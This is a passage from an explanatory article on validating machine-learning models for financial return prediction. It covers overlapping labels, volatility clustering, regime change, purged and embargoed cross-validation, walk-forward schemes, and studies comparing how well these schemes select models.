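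Forecasters also measure predictability by the out-of-sample R², the proportion by which a model reduces the squared error of a naive forecast, such as a return of zero. If returns and forecasts are normally distributed around zero, the best possible forecast has a hit rate of

1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π,

so a 52% hit rate corresponds to an R² of only 0.4%. CatBoost's R² was between −0.25% and −0.03%. A negative value can go with a hit rate above 50% because the sizes of the forecasts may be wrong even if slightly more than half the directions are right.

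Such a small advantage can still be worth something to a trader who spreads it over many shares. Before trading costs, portfolios built daily from CatBoost's rankings had Sharpe ratios (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) of 5.7 to 6.7. With costs of 0.4%, every portfolio in the cost analysis lost money. A researcher with only one share has to find the signal in a single series.

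Trading keeps the signal in price data weak. Lommers, El Harzli and Kim (2021) explain in *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* that prices absorb new information quickly and that traders exploit any predictable pattern they find until it fades. Short-term trading and changes in sentiment add noise.

A low measured R² does not prove that returns are unpredictable, however. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* derives a large-sample lower bound on the R² of an ideal model, (R² + L)/(1 + L), where R² is the measured value and L is the fitted model's capacity to overfit noise, which depends only on the predictors. With a hypothetical measured R² of −5% and an L of 0.25, the ideal model would reach at least 16%. The true signal may well be stronger than the fitted models suggest, but a grid search on the same 1,000 days gains little from this, because the shortage of data that hides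 the signal also makes it hard to learn.

### Overlapping labels

The running example predicts the next day's return, so no two labels share a return. Many studies forecast further ahead. With a label horizon of 20 days, Monday's label covers the next 20 returns, and Tuesday's covers 19 of those. A set of 1,000 daily observations then holds only 1,000/20 = 50 labels that share no returns.

The other 950 labels add almost nothing to the precision of an average. If daily returns are independent, two labels k days apart have a correlation of 1 − k/20, which falls to zero at 20 days. Compared with independent labels, the variance of their average is larger by a factor of

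1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/20) + (1 − 2/20) + … + (1 − 19/20)] = 1 + 2 × 9.5 = 20.

The average of 1,000 overlapping labels is therefore as uncertain as the average of 50 independent ones.

The loss of effective observations is slightly smaller for hit rates. If returns are normal and the model forecasts the same direction for long stretches, 1,000 observations shrink by a factor of 14.6, to about 68 effective ones. Neighbouring hits and misses would be less correlated if the forecast changed direction more often, but forecasts for the next 20 days usually change slowly.

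A validation block of 250 days then holds about as much information as 17 independent observations, and the standard error of the hit rate rises from 3.2 to about 12 percentage points. The winning score is inflated in proportion to this standard error, so the inflation can be nearly four times as large as with next-day labels. Overlapping labels can also leak information from the training days into the validation days, depending on how the researcher splits the folds.

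### Volatility clustering

Large price moves tend to follow large price moves, in either direction, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days. A standard model of this pattern, GARCH(1,1), sets

tomorrow's variance = ω + α × (today's return)² + β × today's variance,

where ω, α and β are positive constants. When α + β is close to 1, the effect of one violent day lasts for weeks. The size of tomorrow's move is then partly predictable even if its direction is not.

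Volatility clustering lets a few weeks dominate a validation score. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% on 225 validation days and 4% on the other 25. For a forecast of zero, the quiet days contribute 225 × 1 = 225 units of squared error, and the turbulent days contribute 25 × 16 = 400. A tenth of the days account for 64% of the squared error. If those days fall in a single five-week crisis, the search mostly selects a configuration that suited that crisis. Scores based on profit have the same problem. The hit rate is less sensitive because it gives every day the same weight.

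Forecasts of Chinese convertible bond prices show changes of this size. *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026) uses a random-walk benchmark, which forecasts that tomorrow's price will equal today's. The benchmark's typical error was about 2.0 in the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, then rose to 3.0 in the second half of 2025. In a squared-error score over the whole period, a day from the last half-year would count more than twice as much as an earlier one.

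Simulation can separate volatility clustering from real predictability. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) generated GARCH series with no signal and tuned a model on each. With 100 configurations, the best one's in-sample result had an average absolute z-score (distance from zero in standard errors) of 1.68. On later data it was 0.81, close to the 0.80 expected by chance. With 25 configurations, the in-sample figure was 1.59, almost as high, because the configurations were so similar that they counted as fewer than two independent tries.

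The same experiments included series with a short-lived correlation between successive returns, which the mechanics of trading can produce. On these series, the tuned models' results were even more extreme on later data than in-sample. A good score on later data can therefore reflect an artefact of how prices are recorded, which a trader may be unable to exploit.

### A changing market

Non-stationarity means that the process generating the data changes over time. Lommers and colleagues name three causes: changes in the market environment, trends and seasonal patterns, and relationships that fade because traders exploit them. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025), Capponi, Huang and colleagues distinguish two forms: the same inputs start to imply a different expected return, or the inputs move into a range that was rare in the training data. In the second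 case, a model can fail even though the relationship between inputs and returns has not changed.

For a grid search, it matters most whether the ranking of the configurations changes. Suppose the market alternates between two regimes. In regime A, prices reverse quickly, and a short look-back window works best. In regime B, trends last longer, and the model needs a longer window. The true hit rates in this example are invented.

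| Configuration | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 past days | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| 20 past days | 51.0% | 52.5% |

We assume that the two configurations disagree on 20% of days and that every validation day comes from regime A. The table shows the expected loss in hit rate relative to whichever configuration is better in the period that follows.

| Validation days | Chance of choosing 5 past days | Loss if A continues | Loss if B follows |
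|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 76% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 points | 2.0 points |

More validation data from regime A reduces the loss to zero if regime A continues, but increases it if regime B follows, because the researcher becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

### Splitting the loss into noise and drift

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, express this as an inequality. Let Δ be the true performance gap between two models in the current market, and let Δ̂ be the average gap measured over a validation window. The researcher picks the model that Δ̂ favours. If that is the better model, the loss is zero. If it is the worse one, Δ and Δ̂ lie on opposite sides of zero, so the distance between them is at least as large as Δ, which is exactly what the wrong choice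 costs. In either case,

loss ≤ |Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ drift + noise.

Drift is the largest difference between the current gap and the gap at any time in the window. Noise comes from the limited number of validation days n. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

σ × √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 2M ln(2/δ)/(3n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily difference in score and M is the range of that difference. The result assumes that the observations are independent.

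In the two-regime example, the 5-day configuration leads by 2 points in A and trails by 2 points in B. If B follows A, drift is 4 points no matter how many days of A the researcher has. With 95% probability, noise is at most 9.6 points for 250 validation days and 4.3 points for 1,000. With one year of validation data, noise is still the larger problem, even though the regime change reverses the ranking.

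### Long histories and relevant ones

A longer validation window reduces noise but may include more outdated data. Suppose the market switched from regime A to regime B 100 days before the researcher chooses, so the right choice is now 20 past days. A 100-day window contains only data from B and leads to the right choice 67% of the time. A 50-day window also contains only data from B, but it is noisier and succeeds 62% of the time. With 250 days, most of the data comes from A and the success rate is 44%, worse than a coin toss. With 1,000 days, it is 13%. The best window starts at the switch, but the researcher does not know when that happened.

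Change may also be gradual. If the gap moves by up to 0.01 points a day, drift over a window of k days is at most about 0.01k points, while the standard error of the measured gap is about 45/√k points. Their sum is smallest at around 170 days, where it is still about 5 points. Han and colleagues show that, under gradual drift, the best window length is proportional to the drift speed to the power −2/3, and the remaining error is proportional to the drift speed to the power 1/3. If the market drifted eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and the error twice as large.

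Choosing the length of the training history involves a similar compromise. Capponi and colleagues prove an upper limit on a model's error that has three parts: the error of the best model of that type, the uncertainty from fitting it on limited data, and the change in the market since the start of the training window. A more flexible model reduces the first part but needs more data to control the second, and the added data is older, which increases the third. The best tree depth therefore depends on the length of the training window, and both depend on how fast the market is changing.

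They tested this on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, comparing a penalised linear model trained on the last 64 months with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all past data. In each of the period's three recessions, the linear model beat the random forest in more than half of the industries.

They also compared validation windows of different lengths for choosing among many models. The figures are average out-of-sample R², measured against a forecast of zero.

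| Period | 32 months | 128 months | All history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 recession | 0.9% | −3.1% | −3.1% |
| 2001 recession | 9.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| 2007–2009 recession | −0.1% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 1990–2016 | 2.2% | 4.1% | 4.3% |

A different window was best in each recession, and the longest was best overall. Older data can be more relevant than recent data, because they may include a crisis that resembles the present one. The short window was also noisy, because only a fifth of each month's days went into validation and 32 months supplied about 134 validation days.

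The 1990 result is less clear evidence for short windows than it looks. The data began in September 1987, so the full history during that recession was at most 37 months long, and the 32-month window left out at most five of those months. For most of the recession, the omitted months included the stock market crash of October 1987. That one month probably explains much of the difference between the columns. The 1990 and 2001 recessions also lasted only five and six months in this analysis, which is too short to rank the windows reliably. A method that chose a new validation window for every comparison reached 4.9% over the whole period.

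### Do selected configurations change in practice?

A change in the winning configuration from year to year is weak evidence of drift, because the winner will often change even in a stable market. In the example with a one-point difference and a 64% chance of picking the better configuration, two separate validation years give different winners with probability 2 × 0.64 × 0.36, or 46%.

Souza (2026), in *Performance-Driven Causal Signal Engineering for Financial Markets under Non-Stationarity*, repeated a grid search many times on one-minute prices of the euro and bitcoin from January 2022 to December 2025. Both were priced in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar. In each round, the software scored the configurations on a validation block and traded with the best one over the next block of equal length. The search also covered the length of the training window, from half a day to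 just over eight days.

Souza counted how often the search selected each hyperparameter value and plotted the frequencies separately for the two markets. The selections varied between rounds, but a count over four years does not record their order, so it cannot distinguish a lasting shift from random switching. Souza did not compare the counts with those expected from noise alone, and accepts that some overfitting to each validation block is unavoidable. The study therefore does not show how much of the variation comes from the market.

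In *Chain-structured neural architecture search for financial time series forecasting*, Levchenko, Rappos and colleagues (2024) searched for the best network structures for predicting whether Japanese, German and US bond series would rise over the next 5 or 10 days. Each dataset had about 4,000 days, split chronologically into 70% training, 20% validation and 10% test data. They ran nine searches of 300 configurations each on every dataset. Because a network's result also depends on its random starting values, they trained each configuration 15 times and averaged the scores.

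On the US data, tuned networks reached a ROC AUC of 0.60 on the validation days, where 0.50 is chance. On the test days, no selected network averaged above 0.50. The best test averages were 0.56 for Germany and 0.54 for Japan. Levchenko and colleagues believe the US market changed in roughly the last year of their data.

That is possible, but noise and selection bias could also explain the drop. The 400 test days hold only 40 to 80 non-overlapping labels, and the 800 validation days hold 80 to 160. On that rough count, the difference between a validation and a test AUC has a standard error of 0.08 to 0.11, about as large as the drop. The reported standard deviation of 0.02 for the US validation score reflects only variation between repeated training runs. Averaging over 15 runs removes luck in the starting values, but not luck in the validation days, because every run uses the same ones.

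The accuracy of the convertible-bond forecasts also changed from one period to the next. A small neural network had an R² of 0.45% against the random walk in the second half of 2024, then −0.35% and −0.78% in the following two half-years. A larger network did slightly better at first but fell to −2.4% in the last period. Only that last result had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

Profit can also drop on later data for a more ordinary reason, which is that the settings that turn forecasts into trades don't suit the forecaster. In *MadEvolve* (2026), language models repeatedly revise trading programs to improve them. One revised forecaster made about 2.5 times the baseline's profit on validation data, but only $27,842 in the 2025 test period, compared with $46,791 for the baseline. After the settings were recalibrated, the revised forecaster made $159,967 and the baseline $103,089. The market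 was the same in both comparisons, so much of the revised forecaster's initial shortfall came from the settings.

Even when the best configuration really changes, keeping the old one may reduce performance only slightly if neighbouring settings perform almost equally well. In *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026), the three hyperparameters of the return forecast had a smooth effect on performance between 2006 and 2026. One of them sets how quickly older data lose weight in the forecast. Changing it to 315 days raised the Sharpe ratio for the whole period by only 0.01.

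## How can a price series be cut into folds, and what does each cut cost?

Each way of cutting the 1,000 days into folds sets which days a model trains on and which days count towards its score. For the same 100 configurations, this choice affects how noisy the scores are, whether they are too high, and which configuration scores best. All the schemes below use days 1 to 1,000 and leave out the test period.

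### Schemes that train only on the past

The simplest scheme is the single holdout from the running example, which trains on days 1–750 and scores on days 751–1,000. It takes one fit per configuration but scores forecasts on only a quarter of the days.

Walk-forward validation repeats the holdout at several dates. The expanding version trains on all the data up to each date, while the rolling version trains on a fixed-length window and drops the oldest days. In this example, both start with 500 training days and test on blocks of 100 days.

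| Fit | Expanding window trains on | Rolling window trains on | Both score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–500 | 1–500 | 501–600 |
| 2 | 1–600 | 101–600 | 601–700 |
| 3 | 1–700 | 201–700 | 701–800 |
| 4 | 1–800 | 301–800 | 801–900 |
| 5 | 1–900 | 401–900 | 901–1,000 |

A rolling window makes sense if old data have become misleading. Otherwise, it discards useful data. The models in the rolling version train on 500 days on average, compared with 700 in the expanding version.

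*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) describes several ways to split a series. The usual expanding scheme cuts it into equal blocks and starts by training on the first one alone. With 1,000 days and ten blocks, the first model trains on only 100 days. A trimmed version averages the scores from just the last six blocks, for which the model has at least 400 training days. Another version skips a whole block between training and validation. Repeated holdout picks dates at random, and on the same series it would train on the 600 days before each date and score the next 100.

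### Schemes that also train on later days

K-fold cross-validation scores every day once. Shuffled 5-fold assigns days to the five folds at random, so a validation day's neighbours are usually in the training set.

Blocked 5-fold keeps the days in order, so the folds are days 1–200, 201–400, 401–600, 601–800 and 801–1,000. To score days 401–600, a model trains on days 1–400 and 601–1,000. Day 500 is now 100 days from the nearest training day, and only days near the two ends of the block are close to any training day.

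The hv-block scheme, which Racine proposed in 2000, puts a gap on both sides of the validation block. As Schnaubelt (2019) defines it in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, the block has 2v + 1 days, the researcher deletes h days on either side of it, and the block moves forward one day at a time. In a 1,000-day series with v = 50 and h = 20, one block covers days 450–550. The researcher deletes days 430–449 and 551–570 and trains on the other 859. There are 900 such blocks, so a grid of 100 configurations needs 90,000 fits. Using five or ten fixed blocks with the same gaps requires fewer fits.

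### Purging and embargo

Gaps matter most when the label reaches several days ahead. Two neighbouring days have similar inputs, and their labels share most of their returns. If one is in the training set and the other in the validation fold, a model can score well by repeating the label it has already seen, even if the inputs have no predictive value (López de Prado, 2017, *The 7 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*).

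Purging deletes the training days whose labels overlap with validation labels, and an embargo deletes some further days after the validation block. With 20-day labels and days 401–600 as the validation fold, the procedure is:

1. The label of day 401 covers the returns of days 402–421, and the label of day 600 covers those of days 601–620. Together, the validation labels cover the returns of days 402–620.
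2. Before the fold, the label of day 381 ends with day 401 and does not overlap. The label of day 382 ends with day 402 and does. The researcher purges days 382–400.
3. After the fold, the label of day 619 begins with the return of day 620, which also belongs to a validation label. The researcher purges days 601–619.
4. An embargo of 10 days removes days 620–629.
5. The model trains on days 1–381 and 630–1,000, or 752 days in all.

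The next-day labels of the running example need no purging.

López de Prado applies the embargo only after the fold. A training label that ends before the fold begins contains only what a trader could have known at the time, but the inputs for a training day just after the fold may include returns that belong to the validation labels.

López de Prado suggests an embargo of about 1% of the sample, which is 10 days here. This looks too small for a short price history, because the embargo shrinks with the sample while the model's look-back stays the same. If a model uses 20 past days, the inputs of day 630 cover days 611–630, and the first ten of those returns also belong to the label of day 600. An embargo of 20 days would remove every such overlap. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) instead recommends a gap equal to the label horizon plus two or three times the period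 over which the inputs and losses stay correlated.

The test period needs a gap as well. The 20-day label for day 1,000 runs to day 1,020, so a researcher who trains on all 1,000 days should start the test on day 1,020.

Purging works only with contiguous blocks. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, describe a modified k-fold that shuffles the days and then deletes training days too close to any validation day, and they warn that this may leave too little training data. With 20-day labels and five folds, a training day is kept only if the 19 days on each side of it are all training days too. The chance of that is roughly 0.8³⁸, or about 1 in 5,000, so on average less than one of the 800 training days would remain.

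### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Walk-forward validation replays history once, in chronological order. López de Prado's *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018) contrasts this with backtests that simulate scenarios that did not happen. Combinatorial purged cross-validation is one way to build such backtests.

The researcher cuts the 1,000 days into 10 groups of 100 and holds out every possible pair of groups in turn, which makes 10 × 9/2 = 45 splits. In one split, the validation days are 201–300 and 601–700. With 20-day labels and a 10-day embargo, the researcher deletes days 182–200, 301–329, 582–600 and 701–729 from the training set, which leaves 704 days.

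Each group is held out in nine of the 45 splits, so every day gets nine forecasts, each from a different model. The researcher can arrange these forecasts into nine complete paths through the 1,000 days and calculate a hit rate or a profit for each path. In general, holding out k of N groups gives C(N, k) splits and C(N, k) × k/N paths, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k groups from N. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) held out 8 of 10 groups. This gave 45 splits and 36 paths but left each model only about 3.5 years of training data.

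All nine paths contain the same 1,000 returns and differ only in the models that made the forecasts, so they are less informative than nine independent paths would be. The spread between them shows how much the result depends on the training data, but it is weak evidence of how the configuration would do in a market outside the record.

### Three demands that no scheme can meet together

Li proved that there is a conflict between three reasonable demands on a validation scheme. The training sets should be large, because the researcher will fit the final model on all 1,000 days and a model fitted on 500 may behave differently. The validation days should cover most of the history, which reduces noise and includes more kinds of market conditions. And the models should train only on past data, as they will in use.

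Li measures each scheme on a sample of T days with four numbers:

- **α** is the size of the smallest training set in any fold, divided by T.
- **β** is the share of the T days that count towards the score in at least one fold.
- **Λ** is the number of training days that come after a fold's first validation day, divided by T, in the fold where this number is largest.
- **δ** is the shortest distance in days from any validation day to a later training day in the same fold. If no fold trains on later days, δ is infinite.

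Every scheme then satisfies

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ.

If the models train only on the past, Λ is zero and the rule becomes α + β ≤ 1. If the earliest validation day is day p, there are at most T − p + 1 validation days. The model that predicts day p can train only on the p − 1 days before it, so the smallest training set has at most p − 1 days. These two counts add up to at most T, and dividing by T gives the rule. In the walk-forward example, p is 501, which leaves 500 days to train the first model and 500 days to score.

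In general, if the model that predicts day p trains on more than p − 1 days, the extra days must come from after day p, and they count towards Λ.

The table gives the coordinates for the 1,000-day examples. The last three rows assume 20-day labels, and the purged schemes have a 10-day embargo.

| Scheme | Fits per configuration | α | β | Λ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | infinite |
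| Expanding walk-forward | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | infinite |
| Rolling walk-forward | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | infinite |
| Shuffled 5-fold | 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Blocked 5-fold | 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| hv-block, v = 50, h = 20 | 900 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.88 | 21 |
| Purged 5-fold | 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.77 | 30 |
| Combinatorial purged, 2 of 10 groups | 45 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.77 | 30 |

In the first three rows, α and β add up to 1, the maximum possible without training on later days. A researcher who wants wider coverage from walk-forward validation has to start it earlier, with a smaller first training set. Li also shows that if equal validation blocks covered the whole history, the models would train on less than half of it on average.

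A second rule limits the gap δ to at most (1 − α)T whenever a fold trains on any later data (Λ > 0). For example, a fold that trains on 800 of the 1,000 days leaves out only 200, so if it trains on later data, some validation day has a later training day within 200 days. Each day added to the gap also removes a day from training.

### How much harm do later training days do?

Li's third result limits the leakage at a validation day. Suppose the loss on one day is never larger than M in absolute value. Then the expected loss differs from what it would be if the later training data were independent of everything up to that day by at most

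2M × mix(δ),

where δ is now the distance from that validation day to the nearest later training day. The mixing coefficient, mix(δ), measures how strongly the series up to one day is related to the series from δ days later onwards. It is the largest error anyone could make in the probability of an event by treating the two stretches as independent.

This limit does not depend on the number of later training days, and a single one next to the validation day can do more harm than four hundred that are far enough away. If the dependence fades exponentially with a time constant of 10 days, every extra 23 days of gap divides the limit by ten. Overlapping labels delay the fading, since two 20-day labels share returns until they are 20 days apart. A researcher who also wants to rule out leakage from earlier training days adds a matching term for the gap before the validation day.

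The limit covers the worst possible model, so the actual leakage is often much smaller. It also doesn't account for changes in the market. A model trained on days 601–1,000 has seen how the market changed after day 600, which a trader predicting days 401–600 could not have seen. If the change was lasting, no gap of practical length removes that advantage. Li therefore recommends purged k-fold for comparing configurations when the market seems stable, and expanding walk-forward when it doesn't or when the researcher wants to report expected live performance.

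### False skill on pure noise

Li tested the schemes on eight artificial series in which nothing is predictable and averaged the results. Each series has 3,000 independent random returns, and each label is the sum of the next 20 returns. The inputs are four weighted averages of past returns that give less weight to older days, with half-lives of 5, 10, 20 and 40 days. The model is the simplest nearest-neighbour method, which finds the training day with the most similar inputs and predicts that day's label. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual labels, and its true value is zero.

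| Scheme | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous (blocked) 5-fold | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Purged 5-fold | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Expanding walk-forward with gap | +0.017 | 0.015 |
| Holdout of the last 20% with gap | +0.044 | 0.028 |

With shuffled folds, the day before or after a validation day is usually in the training set. Its averages are almost the same as the validation day's, so the model often picks it, and its label shares 19 of its 20 returns with the validation label. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to a hit rate of roughly 60%, far above what serious studies find for daily returns.

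Contiguous 5-fold has the same α, β and Λ, yet its false skill is too small to detect. Only about 160 of the 3,000 days lie within 20 days of a boundary between folds. A 1,000-day series cut into five folds would also have about 160 such days, but they would be 16% of the sample instead of 5%, so purging matters more on a short price history. The holdout result of +0.044 is within two standard errors of zero. Its standard error is more than twice that of 5-fold because the holdout scores only a fifth of the days.

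Li then trained the model on all days except those within a certain distance of the validation day, and widened this gap step by step.

| Days removed on each side | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

As the gap widens, the false skill fades faster than the overlap between the labels. With two days removed on each side, the nearest training day still shares 17 of the 20 returns, but its averages have changed, and the most similar training day is often from another part of the series. A gap of 14 days was enough here, though a model with smoother inputs might need the full 20.

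Nearest-neighbour prediction is close to a worst case for leakage because the model copies a single label, but leakage affects other models too. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared validation schemes for LSTMs, which are neural networks that read sequences, when the input sequences are built before the data is split. Ten-fold cross-validation was the most vulnerable, and in some settings the leak changed the measured error by more than 20%.

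### When is ordinary k-fold valid?

The rule against ordinary k-fold on time series has an important exception. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that k-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors, provided the series is stationary. Such a model's only inputs are past values of the series it predicts. Its errors are uncorrelated if it uses enough past values to capture whatever pattern there is, so that one day's error does not help predict the next day's. In the paper's experiments, k-fold did better than out-of-sample evaluation and than schemes that delete neighbouring days.

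The running example may well qualify, because it predicts the next return from past returns, and daily returns are so weakly correlated that the errors should be too. It would not qualify with 20-day labels, because the labels of two neighbouring days share 19 daily returns, which makes their errors correlated.

A researcher can test the condition with an R function by Caceres and Hyndman, which runs k-fold cross-validation on an autoregressive model and then uses the Ljung-Box test to check whether the errors are correlated over time. If the test is significant, the model is missing part of the pattern and the cross-validated error may be too low, so they instruct users not to use the result.

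Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that even uncorrelated errors do not make k-fold unbiased on a finite sample. Write each return as a predictable part μ plus noise ε, and let f be the forecast from a model fitted without that day. The squared error of the forecast is

(μ + ε − f)² = ε² + 2ε(μ − f) + (μ − f)².

The first term is the same for every configuration, and the last term is the one the researcher wants to compare. The middle term averages zero if the days are independent. In a time series, though, day 500's return includes that day's noise and is an input for day 501, which is in the training set. The fitted model therefore depends slightly on the noise in the return it is tested on, so the middle term may not average zero. Its size can differ between configurations, so it can change which one is selected.

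Lusompa shows that this bias disappears as the sample grows but does not measure how large it is at 1,000 days. For daily returns it is probably small compared with the noise in the scores, because each day's return is only weakly related to the next. Lusompa suggests blocked schemes as a safer choice, and on a price series they take no more work than shuffling.

### How the cut changes the winner

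Leakage raises the scores of some configurations much more than others, so it can change their ranking. Suppose a researcher runs the grid of boosted trees with 20-day labels and shuffled folds. Trees five levels deep with a weak penalty can isolate a few neighbouring days and repeat their label, while trees with one level and a strong penalty can hardly do so. The deep configurations gain most from the leak and tend to win, but their advantage disappears on future data. The more such configurations the grid contains, the more likely the winner is to be the one that gained most from the leak.

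Small training sets distort the ranking in the opposite direction and favour simple models. Schnaubelt derives an approximation for a model with one coefficient, in which each value is φ times the previous one plus noise. Leaving out a small term for change within the training window, the model's out-of-sample R² is

R² ≈ φ_v² − (φ_v − φ_t)² − (1 − φ_t²)/n,

where φ_t is the coefficient during the training period, φ_v the coefficient during validation, and n the number of training days. The second term is the loss from a changed market, and the third is the loss from estimating the coefficient on limited data.

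If φ = 0.05 in both periods, the best possible R² is 0.25%. Estimating the coefficient lowers out-of-sample R² by about 1/n, or 0.20 percentage points with 500 training days and 0.10 with 1,000. A hypothetical richer model could reach 0.50%, but it has three coefficients, and estimating each one lowers R² by about 1/n.

| Training days | One coefficient | Three coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | −0.10% |
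| 800 | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.20% |

Rolling validation with 500-day windows favours the simple model, although the richer one would be better after the final fit on 1,000 days. The rolling result is right only if the researcher also plans to trade with a model fitted on 500 days. Expanding walk-forward validation from day 500 also favours the simple model on average. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 900 days, favours the richer one.

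The second term in the formula is the reason to train on nearby days. If the market drifts steadily in one direction, φ_t and φ_v differ more when the training and validation periods are further apart. Walk-forward validation keeps the newest training data next to the validation block, whereas blocked 5-fold also predicts days 1–200 from days 201–1,000.

Validating on a small part of the series makes the scores noisier and ties them to the conditions of one period. For next-day labels, the standard error of a hit rate falls from 3.2 points on the holdout's 250 days to 2.2 points on the walk-forward scheme's 500 days and about 1.6 points on all 1,000. If 100 independent configurations have no skill, the expected inflation in the best one's hit rate falls in proportion, from 7.9 points to 5.6 and 4.0.

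Coverage also determines which market conditions the configurations are tested in. In the earlier two-regime example, using 5 past days beat using 20 by 2 points in regime A and lost by 2 points in regime B. Suppose days 1–700 belong to regime B and days 701–1,000 to regime A. The holdout contains only regime A, so 5 past days lead by 2 points on average. The walk-forward blocks contain 200 days of B and 300 of A, so the lead shrinks to 0.4 points. Blocked 5-fold covers all 1,000 days, so 20 past days lead instead, by 0.8 points.

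Li warns that settings tuned on a holdout from late in a bull market can fail in the bear market that follows. In this example, though, the holdout picks the better configuration if regime A continues after day 1,000, and blocked 5-fold cross-validation does if regime B returns.

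## Which way of cutting folds picks the best configuration?

No scheme picks the best configuration often, and most do about equally well. The main exception is the single holdout, the scheme in the running example, which did clearly worse than the rest in a comparison on more than 3,000 time series. There is much less evidence from price data, and people who build trading models still disagree about whether to use walk-forward validation or k-fold.

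### Ten schemes on 3,111 series

In a 2021 study, Cerqueira and colleagues collected 3,111 real time series with at least 500 observations each. Most were daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, and they came from finance, industry, demographics and the wider economy. The researchers set aside the last 30% of each series as a test period and used the first 70% to score the same 50 models under each of ten schemes. The models were different settings of 11 learning methods, including random forests, boosted trees and penalised regressions, and each predicted the next value of a series from its past values.

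They counted how often a scheme's winner was also the best of the 50 models in the test period. They also calculated what a wrong choice cost:

loss = 100 × (winner's test error − best model's test error) / best model's test error.

The error is the root mean squared error, and the loss is zero when the scheme picks the best model. The table gives the median loss for all series and for the 371 short ones (fewer than 1,000 observations).

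| Scheme | Best model picked | Loss, all series | Loss, short series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding walk-forward | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Blocked k-fold | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Blocked k-fold with gaps (hv-blocked) | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% |
| Shuffled k-fold, neighbours deleted | 7% | 0.30% | 1.33% |
| Expanding walk-forward with a gap | 9% | 0.30% | 1.48% |
| Shuffled k-fold | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |
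| Rolling walk-forward | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% |
| Expanding walk-forward, earliest folds dropped | 9% | 0.35% | 1.39% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |

A random pick would find the best of 50 models 2% of the time, so every scheme beat chance, but even the best schemes failed to find it nine times out of ten. The single holdout had a far larger loss than any other scheme. The losses of the other nine were within 0.07 points of each other, and varied much more than that from one series to the next. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that these nine don't differ significantly and advise against the single holdout unless the series is long.

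The success rates are low partly because the study defines the best model as the one with the lowest error in a single test period, and part of that model's lead is luck. Even someone who knew every model's true error would often fail to pick it. The problem is worse for short series, whose test periods hold only 150 to 300 observations, and this probably explains some of their larger losses.

The rolling scheme in this study was also extreme. It trained each model on a single block, a tenth of the available data, which on a short series meant 35 to 70 observations. Its poor result shows the drawback of very short training windows and is not evidence against a 500-day window.

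A loss of 0.28% would be harmless for many business forecasts, but for daily returns it would more than cancel the advantage of a model with a 52% hit rate, whose root mean squared error is only 0.2% lower than that of a zero forecast. Models on a return grid usually differ less from one another than the 50 models here do, so the losses should be smaller, but the gain a researcher hopes to find is also smaller.

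### Why a poor error estimate can still rank models well

A 2019 study by Cerqueira and colleagues instead measured how close each scheme's error estimate came to the error that a model later made. They used 62 real series, half of them stationary according to a statistical test. Shuffled k-fold gave the best estimates on the stationary half and some of the worst on the other half. Over all 62 series, a holdout repeated at random dates did best, with the single holdout close behind. Cerqueira and colleagues wrote in 2021 that shuffled k-fold had given the worst estimates in an extended version of the study, which covered 174 series.

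The schemes rank very differently when used to choose a model. Shuffled k-fold was close to the best schemes over all series and ranked second of the ten on short series, while the single holdout came last.

Bias explains much of the reversal. In the 2019 study, k-fold schemes tended to underestimate the error, and holdout and walk-forward schemes tended to overestimate it. A bias that all models share doesn't change their ranking. Shuffled k-fold also scores every observation and, with ten folds, trains each model on 90% of the data, so its comparisons are less noisy.

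The average error on the holdout is a good guide to future average error, because the last stretch of a series usually resembles the future more than earlier stretches do, for example in volatility. But the holdout compares 50 models on less than a third of the data, so noise hides small differences between them.

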